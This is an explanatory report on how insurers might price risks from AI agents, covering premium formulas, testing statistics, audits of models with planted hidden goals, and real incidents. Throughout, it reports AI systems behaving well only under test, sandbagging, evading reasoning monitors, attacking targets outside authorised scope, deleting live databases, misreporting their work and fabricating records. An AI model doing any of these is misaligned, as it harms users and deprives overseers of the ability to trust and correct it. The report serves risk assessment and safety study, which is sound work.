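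Suppose that 90 percent of the refund agent's requests are simple, with a 1 percent error rate, and 10 percent are disputed, with an 11 percent error rate. Its overall error rate is 2 percent. If the retailer sells a defective product and disputed requests rise to 30 percent, the overall rate doubles to 4 percent, even though the agent is no worse at handling either kind. An underwriter who has a separate error rate for each kind can calculate in advance the effect of such a change in the mix of requests, which is called covariate shift.

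Now suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. A request made on day 20 no longer qualifies for a refund, so an agent that still applies the old rule gets every such request wrong. This kind of change in the right answer is called concept drift. It was the main problem with the fraud model that failed during Covid, when short-notice hotel bookings stopped being a good sign of fraud. Underwriters cannot tell from past data how often the right answers will change, so they have to rely on stress tests and judgement.

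In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, von Gablenz says the company uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to put an upper bound on a model's failure probability. If 99 past cases and one new case come from the same process, and all 100 are ranked by the size of the model's error, the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 5 percent chance of being among the five worst. This holds for any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. But the new case must come from the same process as the old ones, so covariate shift and concept drift can invalidate the bound.

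Generative AI is harder to assess because there is rarely only one correct way to write an answer. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*, Berger nevertheless calls a hallucination "just an error", like those of the other AI systems his team insures. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* (February 2024, according to Carrier Management, 2024) sets out what the company would need to price the risk of hallucinations. The developer should tie the assessment to a single specified task, restrict the inputs the model accepts, and define precisely what counts as a hallucination. The tests should cover all permitted inputs or a representative sample. An agent that handles only refunds might meet these conditions, but a general-purpose assistant would have difficulty.

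The paper also deals with faults in the foundation model, which the developer does not control. If the insurer detects or expects a significant decline in the model's performance, it could change the fee, change the guaranteed threshold, or pause the policy. A pause would protect Munich Re from accumulation risk but withdraw cover when customers most needed it. In the retailer's case, a pause one month into a year-long fault would leave the company uninsured for the other eleven months. A buyer should ask whether the insurer can pause the policy and how much notice it must give.

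### Test scores in place of claims

A newly built agent has no record for an underwriter to examine. Trout and colleagues propose using test results as "quasi-actuarial data" until claims accumulate. AIUC, the lead author's employer, sells such tests. The paper gives a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

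The first three terms give the expected loss, which is $500,000 for the retailer's ordinary errors. The system factor reflects the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor reflects where it works. Trout and colleagues do not assign values to the factors, but suppose they are 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for financial work and 1.8 for accumulation. With a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is about $1.2 million.

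If the underwriter multiplies all the factors together, halving the agent's ordinary error rate also halves the charge for accumulation. That is right only if a shared fault would also do half as much damage.

An insurer can estimate severity partly from incidents that do not involve AI, since a data leak or bad financial advice costs much the same whether a person or an agent is responsible. To estimate probability, the insurer would run the agent through realistic tasks and count its failures. These results describe the agent in its current form, while industry averages would include agents with very different safeguards.

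To be 95 percent confident that the retailer's agent fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks, an assessor would need about 30,000 representative trials without a failure. With the same confidence, 1,000 trials without a failure would show only that the agent fails on no more than 0.3 percent of tasks. At that rate, expected losses would be $15 million a year, compared with $500,000 at one failure in 10,000. Large samples are affordable where software can check the answers, but they cost much more where a person has to judge each one.

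Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to find how severe a loss could be, such as by identifying the most sensitive data an attacker can extract. A successful attack shows that a loss of that size is possible, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it is not, because another attacker may be more skilled. Adversarial tests alone also do not show how often losses will occur. Munich Re suggests estimating the frequency of privacy losses from the success rate of simulated attacks, but the insurer would still have to estimate how many real attacks to expect.

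Exposure is easier to measure. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's revenue or headcount, but these may stay the same when an agent goes from one million tasks to two million. Trout and colleagues recommend measuring usage directly, for example by counting requests to the model, much as some car insurers record how far and how well a customer drives. They say that, anecdotally, usage jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full production.

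They also want insurers to keep testing after the sale, on a cycle like AIUC-1's, and to give policyholders time to fix problems before raising the premium or refusing to renew. Later, model providers and cloud companies could automatically supply much of the information, including which model version a customer runs, whether it has switched off content filters and how often its agent makes payments. Insurers could also use this data to track accumulation by counting how many of their policyholders depend on the same model version.

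### Pricing from an agent's action log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, by Binyan Xu and three colleagues at universities in Hong Kong and Hangzhou, starts its premium calculation with the log of an agent's actions. It prices each task for a particular customer instead of setting one price per product, because the damage an agent can do depends on where it works.

Their rules first score how irreversible each action is. Reading a file scores 0, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. They multiply this by a weighted sum of four other ratings, which cover how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when the action occurred and how clearly the log ties a loss to it. The score for the whole task gives 60 percent weight to the average action and 40 percent to the worst ones, so that one dangerous step does not disappear among many harmless ones. A standard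 curve converts the score into a probability of failure. The expected claim then follows from that probability, the likely size of the loss, the strength of the evidence that the agent caused it, and the terms of the policy. The premium is:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR₉₅

CVaR₉₅, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The insurer chooses θ and λ, which set the charges for ordinary costs and for bad outcomes.

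In one worked case, an agent repairs some code and then converts a customer's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files, but it runs the conversion without a rehearsal, and that step dominates the score. The estimated chance of failure is 22.1 percent, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The paper estimates CVaR₉₅, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes, at about $18,327 and, with a small fixed fee, calculates a premium of $12,324. That CVaR₉₅ looks too low. If a failure costs $29,200 on average and happens 22 percent of the time, the worst 5 percent of outcomes must average at least $29,200, which would make the premium about $15,600. At either premium, the customer would do better to have a person check the conversion first, since the paper assumes that a review costs a software company $80.

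In a test of the pricing on 25,000 synthetic tasks, a single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on the customer's details and the log differed by $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. Such pricing can lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers have good reason to leave and the insurer has to raise the price for the riskier ones who stay.

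The improvement from $17,700 to $569 is less impressive than it sounds, because the expected losses came from the researchers' own simulator. The simulator drew a failure probability for each task, generated the log's risk features from it with a little random noise, and tested the prices against the same probability. Real logs were much less informative. In 5,000 real coding runs, the score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

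The dollar labels on the real logs also came from the researchers' rules, not from insurance claims. A second expert checked the suggested labels for 300 coding tasks and accepted 295 unchanged, but seeing a suggested label first makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the loss is marked as fully sound in only 53.7 percent of cases and partly sound in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the review does not confirm the size of the losses.

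For 1,000 of the real coding logs, the researchers calculated what would happen if someone intervened whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. This would have reduced CVaR₉₅ by 72 percent, to about $3,100, and required intervention in 18.8 percent of tasks. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce it, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. This suggests that insurers could use logs to decide which actions need approval, although the estimated saving depends on the same invented loss figures.

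Even with better measurement, the simulated insurer was not safe. When it added a moderate charge to premiums to allow for bad outcomes, they covered claims and administrative costs only 23.8 percent of the time. A much larger charge raised this to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers were willing to buy. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance, so real insurers would have more protection.

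The researchers conclude that only an agent with a defined role is insurable, meaning one with a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable work. They support this with a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs to observe before log-based pricing is sure to beat a single price. That requirement grows with the number of features needed to describe a log. A defined role keeps the number of features finite, while an unrestricted agent could do almost anything. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not prove general-purpose agents are impossible to price. An insurer could compress their logs into a few features, but it would have trouble justifying its choice of features to a customer or a claims adjuster.

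### Where a hidden goal would affect the price

None of these methods estimates the chance that an agent has a hidden goal. Trout and colleagues list scheming among the ways agents fail, but their pricing formula has no term for it. A hidden goal would make other terms in the formula wrong.

| Method | Terms that a hidden goal would affect | Why the estimate could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Future error rate | The past record may contain no situation in which the goal led to harm |
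| Trout and colleagues | Probability and accumulation loading | The agent may behave well in tests, and every agent built on the same model may share the goal |
| *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* | Failure probability and chance of a shared fault | Harmful actions may look like permitted ones in the log |

Multiplying frequency by severity gives the right expected loss only if errors are no more common in expensive tasks than in cheap ones. An agent with a hidden goal might concentrate its errors where they serve that goal. If the retailer's agent still made 100 errors a year, but on payments averaging $50,000, the loss would be $5 million instead of $500,000.

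In Prosiegel's terms, an agent that behaves well only under assessment creates a covariate shift, because test inputs contain signs of a test that work inputs lack. An underwriter could correct for this with enough data on how the agent behaves when it does not expect a check. Random audits of completed work would come closest to providing that data, because the agent cannot predict them. They would still miss a goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances.

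*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* excludes agents that create new goals during deployment, because insurers have no comparable histories for them. Insurers would have the same problem with a model that acquired a goal in training and has not yet acted on it, but they would not know that the exclusion applied.

An underwriter could add a separate term to the expected loss: the probability of a hidden goal multiplied by the extra loss it would cause. If the extra loss were $50 million, a 1 percent probability would add $500,000 and a 0.1 percent probability would add $50,000. No claims data can show which probability is closer to the truth. A test for hidden goals could narrow the range if the insurer knew the test's detection rate. Without that rate, the insurer cannot work out how much a clean result should reduce the premium. If the initial probability is 1 percent, a clean result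 from a test that finds nine hidden goals in ten, with no false alarms, would lower it to about 0.1 percent. A test that finds half of them would lower it to about 0.5 percent, and one that finds none would leave it at 1 percent.

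## Whether tests can find a hidden goal

An insurer learns something from a clean test result only if a worse agent would probably have failed the test. For ordinary errors, the insurer can calculate how much it has learned.

Suppose the refund agent makes a wrong payment on a share p of its tasks. An assessor gives it n test tasks, chosen independently from the mix it will meet at work. The agent gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5 percent chance, the assessor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent.

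That still allows 600 failures in a million tasks, which would cost $3 million a year at $5,000 each. The bound is weaker if the tests are not independent. If the 5,000 tests are 100 requests, each reworded 50 times, the assessor may have learned little more than from 100 tests, for which the bound is 3 percent. The bound also does not apply to adversarial tests, such as ElevenLabs' 5,000 simulations, because they are not a sample of ordinary work.

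### A condition that the tests leave out

Suppose the agent pays improper refunds to customers who offer a good review, but only when nothing about the request suggests a test. If 2 percent of real requests fit that description, the agent would make 20,000 improper payments in a million tasks, about 33 times as many as the bound allows. It would still pass all 5,000 tests, because none of them fits that description.

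The formula assumes that each test has the same chance of failure as a real task. Here the chance is zero in tests and 2 percent on real tasks. If the assessor ran 50,000 tests, the calculated bound would fall to 0.006 percent, but the agent would make just as many improper payments.

Misbehavior is easier to find by testing when the condition that triggers it is only rare. If the agent misbehaved on one real request in 2,000, whether or not it suspected a test, 5,000 representative tests would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one such request. More tests would raise that chance, but they do not help when every test lacks the triggering condition.

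*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem. In its hypothetical example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant would sometimes add a security flaw on purpose. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned. How the company should revise that estimate after the tests depends on what the assistant can work out about its situation.

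| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds a flaw to 1 percent of tasks, whatever the situation | 0.004 percent | Less than 1 in 20,000 | About 100 |
| It chooses how often to add flaws but cannot tell tests from work | 37 percent | 27 percent | About 10 |
| It can always tell tests from work | 100 percent | 50 percent | Up to 10,000 |

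In the middle case, the assistant gains from each flaw it adds at work but gains nothing if the company catches it first. Its best choice is to add a flaw to about one task in 1,000. The tests then catch the misaligned assistant 63 percent of the time and make it behave fairly well if it gets through. In the last case, the tests neither catch the assistant nor make it behave fairly well.

Real agents are likely to fall between those two cases, with occasional clues about whether a task is real. Kovařík and colleagues show that if real work sometimes contains a clue that no test contains, a misaligned assistant may do best to behave well until it sees that clue, and extra tests will not improve the chance of catching it. Testing also depends on the assessor noticing harm when it happens. If the person grading the refund agent's tests accepts an improper refund as a reasonable judgement, the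 agent passes without having to hide anything.

These models are deliberately simple, and the 50 percent starting figure is only an illustration. They also treat the assistant as a skilled strategist, which today's AI systems may not be. But a system can behave differently under test without a strategy, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast copying, so they measured the copying rate during certain periods and removed the organisms that copied too fast. The population evolved to copy slowly during those periods and quickly the rest of the time. No organism had planned this, but the removals had favoured those that behaved differently when measured.

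### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a hidden goal by planting one in a model and counting how many auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this in March 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model without knowing its goal discovered it. The result shows that a hidden goal can be found, but one model and four teams are too few to give an insurer a detection rate.

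Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit it, one stronger than the other, to produce 56 models. Some flattered every user. Others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

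The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, using an extra tool in most configurations, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| Audits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5 percent |
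| Best extra tool, all models | 58.0 percent |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3 percent |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2 percent |

The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest group, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. Deeper access gave the auditor more evidence but also more noise, and it often misread the evidence. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor had summaries that described this directly, but mistook the behavior for flattery.

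The auditor easily found behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, but it rarely discovered through conversation that a model praised only Anthropic researchers. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the auditor found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, but only in the versions trained less strongly against admitting it. A refund agent that favours customers who might leave good reviews is more like this model than the flattering one. An assessor with a good tool can therefore find a goal that depends on who is asking, though the same tool may fail on a model that conceals the goal better.

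An underwriter can put these rates into the previous section's calculation, where a 1 percent chance of a hidden goal and a $50 million loss added $500,000 to the price. If a test finds 58 percent of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts that charge to about $211,000. If it finds 22.2 percent, the charge falls only to about $390,000.

Neither figure is ready to be used in setting a real premium. Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure how often the auditor would have flagged a model without one. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. The researchers warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than goals that arise more diffusely in training. However, a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better.

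An earlier experiment did include harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than the model is able to. The researchers worked at Anthropic, the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart, and could inspect the models' internal activity as well as their answers. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

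The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They classified two of the five correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half. However, training on a single worked example of the task brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

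Taylor and colleagues set the auditors a hard task, since the first team had built the models to fool them. In a practice round, where that team made only a token effort, simpler methods mostly worked and the auditors missed one sandbagger. The researchers decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models and one team of auditors. Still, the false accusations matter as much to the insurance market as the missed sandbagger, because a certifier that rejected three sound agents to catch one bad one would soon lose its applicants to a more lenient competitor.

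### Models that recognise a test

In those experiments, researchers built the difference between test and ordinary behaviour into the model, but some commercial models now show a difference that nobody planted. Schoen and colleagues found that models often recognise an evaluation, and gave causal evidence that they behave better when they believe they are in one. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, published the research in September 2025. *Position* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that deceive their developers, summarises this research and adds that three leading developers have seen models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that larger models recognise tests more often.

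Kovařík and colleagues reprint an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its release, so it first planned to give some wrong answers to stay under the threshold. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of whether it would do that, and gave the right answers. Someone who saw only the score would have recorded good behaviour. An assessor who also reads the reasoning can see that the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test, but cannot tell what it would have done without that suspicion.

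OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of OpenAI's evidence came from a set of hacking problems in which it had left a forbidden shortcut to a correct answer. Sol tried to use the shortcut most of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was easy to recognise as a test. In at least half the cases, Astra's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded.

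The objection does not show that Astra would have cheated if it had not suspected a test. A better-aligned model and a model better at recognising tests would both avoid the shortcut, so the result cannot distinguish between them. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its results show about other situations.

Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a test without giving itself away, the monitors that read its reasoning did not notice. OpenAI stresses that the model was instructed to do this, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its written reasoning. The trend has continued in GPT-6.2 Astra, according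 to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's report on the later model. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at avoiding the monitors.

Developers can partly remedy this by altering a model's internal activity during safety tests so that it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Duan and colleagues recommend this approach, and Anthropic has already used it on its own models. But an assessor can use it only with access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

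### What tests found before release

Some unwanted tendencies are easy to see even in models that recognise when they are being tested. In 2026, AISI gave several models cybersecurity challenges and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope action a model took to reach its goal as an attempt to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests.

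AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September. It tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target relies on. The test ran in a simulation with no connection to real systems, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The model's task was a security test with defined limits, and the attacks went beyond those limits.

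Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive the simulated software developers and argued against correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside them.

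A few dozen tests are usually enough to find a tendency this strong. At an attack rate of 29.2 percent, ten independent runs have a 97 percent chance of including at least one attack. At 6.3 percent, an assessor needs about 46 runs for a 95 percent chance. Thinking of the right situation to test is harder. Transformer reports that AISI used an environment similar to the ones in which agents had already escaped control that summer. AISI calls information from past incidents a valuable tool, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an "urgent and open technical question".

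Astra also did not hide its intentions from the people who gave it the task. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. This looks more like taking an assigned task too far than pursuing a secret goal of its own. An insurer would want to know about both problems, but the test is evidence only about the first.

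AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limit on its results. The model may have noticed signs that the environment was not real, which could have made it more or less careful. An accident in another AISI evaluation suggests that such conduct also occurs outside simulations. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two.

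An underwriter who had both OpenAI's results and AISI's would have trouble deciding whether Astra or Sol is the better risk. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and looked for serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security vendor Socket, reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. That makes Astra about twice as safe as Sol by OpenAI's measure, but it is more than four times as dangerous by AISI's.

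Both measures can be right. OpenAI's tasks resemble everyday programming, while AISI placed the model in a situation that invited an attack. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled hacker. A company that uses a coding agent for routine work should probably give more weight to OpenAI's figure. But on OpenAI's tasks, Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was, and in one flagged case it found a credential and used it to read Slack messages. PocketOS lost its database after an agent did something similar.

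Test results can also stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to fears that current safeguards would be inadequate for future models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work. That is a concern for insurers because policyholders often learn about a problem from the agent's own account of what it did.

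### What an underwriter or certifier can see

Every one of these teams had something that an insurer usually lacks.

| Assessor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | Free conversation with the model, including control of its standing instructions | Found 35.5 percent of planted behaviours |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The model without its usual chat format | Found 58.0 percent |
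| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Internal activity; 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Permission to train the model; 80 more person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 correctly |
| AISI | The model before release, with cyber filters off | Found attacks in 29.2 percent of runs |
| Typical underwriter or certifier | The finished agent, documents and logs | Detection rate for hidden goals unknown |

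The assessor has less access in the last row than in the first. A finished refund agent has fixed instructions and filters, and it may refuse to discuss anything except refunds, so the assessor cannot easily vary the situation in the ways that exposed planted behaviours.

Trout and colleagues list what underwriters should ask about an agent, such as whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and how often people override it. They think the most valuable questions may be about the staff who manage AI risk, including whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. They also suggest chaos testing, in which the assessor feeds faults into a system of several agents to see whether the damage spreads. Good answers and test results should mean smaller losses, but they are not evidence about what the underlying model is pursuing.

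Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of testing depends on the access applicants allow, and they advise insurers to charge noticeably less to applicants who allow deeper access. That works for things the applicant controls, but most agent vendors rent their model from a provider and never see its weights or training data, so they cannot show them to an insurer. Vendors that build on openly available models, such as the Llama model in both experiments, are an exception. An insurer could have an expert inspect those weights directly, although the training data would usually still be unavailable.

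A hidden goal is also hard to find after a loss. Investigators could try to learn why a model acted as it did by examining its internal processing. Trout and colleagues think this is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and providers want to protect their trade secrets.

Insurers and certifiers have an advantage over the laboratories because they can study the agent with its real tools and permissions and audit its completed work. Comparing a sample of the retailer's refunds with customers' reviews might reveal a bias that a laboratory audit missed. But this would work only if someone thought to check the reviews, and only after the agent had begun to act on its goal.

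### Whether insurers need to know the cause

An insurer could reply that it does not need to find hidden goals. Car insurers make money without knowing what each driver was thinking before a crash, because they know how often crashes happen. If agents with a certain design lose $400 a month, the insurer can charge for that loss whether the cause is a hallucination or a secret preference for good reviews.

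This reply is sound when losses are frequent, small, visible and independent across policyholders. Suppose a hidden goal causes the refund agent to overpay by about $30,000 every year, and an annual audit finds the overpayments. After a few years with a few hundred such customers, the insurer will have a reliable average loss. It can then raise the price or require a second approval for refunds without knowing about the goal.

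The reply fails when a single cause can harm all the policyholders at once. Suppose 200 policyholders go five years without a major loss. If their risks are independent, the insurer has 1,000 policy-years of experience, and the upper bound on the annual chance of such a loss is 0.3 percent. If all 200 use one model, and a hidden goal in it would harm all of them in the same year, the insurer effectively has only five years of experience, and the bound rises to 45 percent. Even that figure assumes that the same model stays in use for all five years, but providers replace their models far more often.

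Past losses are also a poor guide when the agent's situation changes. If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from $500 to $50,000, ordinary errors might stay equally common, and the insurer could adjust only the cost of each error. But an agent with a hidden goal may have had a use only for large refunds, so the old frequency of losses may no longer apply.

Other losses are never recorded. If nobody notices that the agent favours certain customers, the retailer makes no claim, and the agent looks safe in the insurer's figures.

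An insurer can protect itself from much of this risk without understanding it. If it caps the payout on each policy and limits how many customers it insures on any one model, it knows the most it can lose from a single event. The cause of a loss may well not matter to an insurer that only wants to stay solvent. This weakens the argument that insurance will keep misaligned agents off the market, because an insurer that limits its losses this way doesn't need to tell those agents from sound ones.

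### Relying on the developer's tests

Insurers could instead rely on people who have better access. An insurer might cover an agent only if the model provider shares the results of its own alignment tests, or those of an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the provider's company. This would solve the access problem without the provider having to give every insurer its model weights.

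The results would be most useful if they covered the exact model version in the insured agent and explained what the testers could and could not do. A provider may update its model between the test and the policy, and a vendor may train the model further. The underwriter would also need results for the whole agent, including any filters. AISI's figures for Astra are for the model without its usual filters, but OpenAI sells it with filters that should block those attacks.

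A provider has an interest in favourable results because they help it sell its models. An embedded evaluator can better resist pressure to produce such results if someone other than the provider pays it and it can publish without the provider's approval. A second opinion was valuable in the case of Astra, because an insurer that had read only OpenAI's summary would have learned that the model was better at staying within its authorised scope, but not that it attacked out-of-scope targets in nearly three in ten simulated runs.

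An evaluator's independence does not help if its tests cannot find a hidden goal. Duan and colleagues point out that regulators and users depend heavily on what developers disclose about their models. If a model deceives its developer, the developer passes on the mistake in good faith. An embedded evaluator who uses the same tests may make the same mistake, and every insurer that relies on the evaluator's report will then repeat it.

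An insurer can therefore reasonably ask an evaluator to show how often it detects hidden goals before relying on a clean result. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models. An evaluator could audit some of them, mixed with unaltered models, without knowing which were which, and then publish its successes and false alarms. AIUC could do the same with its own testers. The detection rate would probably overstate how well an evaluator finds goals that arise by accident, which may leave fainter traces than planted ones. But if an evaluator found only a fifth of the planted behaviours, insurers would have good reason not to lower a premium based on its reports.

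## What recorded incidents and claims show

Insurers can also learn from losses that agents have caused outside the laboratory. Four well-documented cases differ in who lost money and which policy might pay. In two, the final loss was much smaller than first reported.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied for a partial refund and did not get it.

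In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada negligent because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

This was a third-party liability, but it was far too small for business insurance to cover. With the $50,000 deductible from earlier examples, and ignoring the currency difference, an insurer would pay only if at least 62 passengers had won the same amount and the policy counted all their claims as one loss.

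The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, so a tester who asked about bereavement fares and followed the link would have caught the error. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page. The tribunal answered that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

There is only weak evidence that the error was an AI hallucination, though insurers often cite the case as one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted program with a badly written answer could have produced the same words.

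Whether a language model made the error did not affect the airline's liability, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. But it could decide the outcome of a claim under an AI insurance policy. It also matters for pricing, because an insurer that uses the case to estimate how often language models invent company policies may be counting an error that no language model made.

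### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He recovered the data manually.

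According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent's false statement delayed the recovery, so Lemkin lost mainly time. NDTV (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and an investigation. A policy that covers the cost of restoring data might have paid for some of the recovery work. But if Lemkin had filed a claim on the first day, an insurer that believed the agent's statement would have set money aside for the loss of records that still existed.

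It is not entirely clear whether the agent tried to hide the deletion. Trout and colleagues write that it fabricated about 4,000 records as a cover-up. An article from The Register, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, lists a 4,000-record database of fictional people among the agent's "other errors". Making up the records to conceal the deletion would be evidence of deception, but if the agent made them up separately, it may have been an ordinary fabrication.

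When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. Like the reasoning a model displays, this explanation may not describe the actual cause. A time-stamped log of the deletion and of the records' creation would be better evidence.

An assessor could have seen the danger without predicting what the agent would do, by checking whether an agent working on software in development could change the live database. According to Fortune, Replit began automatically separating development from the live database after the accident. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything.

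### PocketOS and the valid token

PocketOS got its data back too. About 30 hours after the deletion, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that his latest usable backup was three months old. He had restored the service from it, with large gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that the hosting company Railway had recovered the data.

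The loss was therefore a few days of disruption instead of three months of records. PocketOS's customers bore much of it. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect vehicles and the car-rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He had contacted lawyers by then, but in his account he mentions no insurance claim and gives no figure for the loss.

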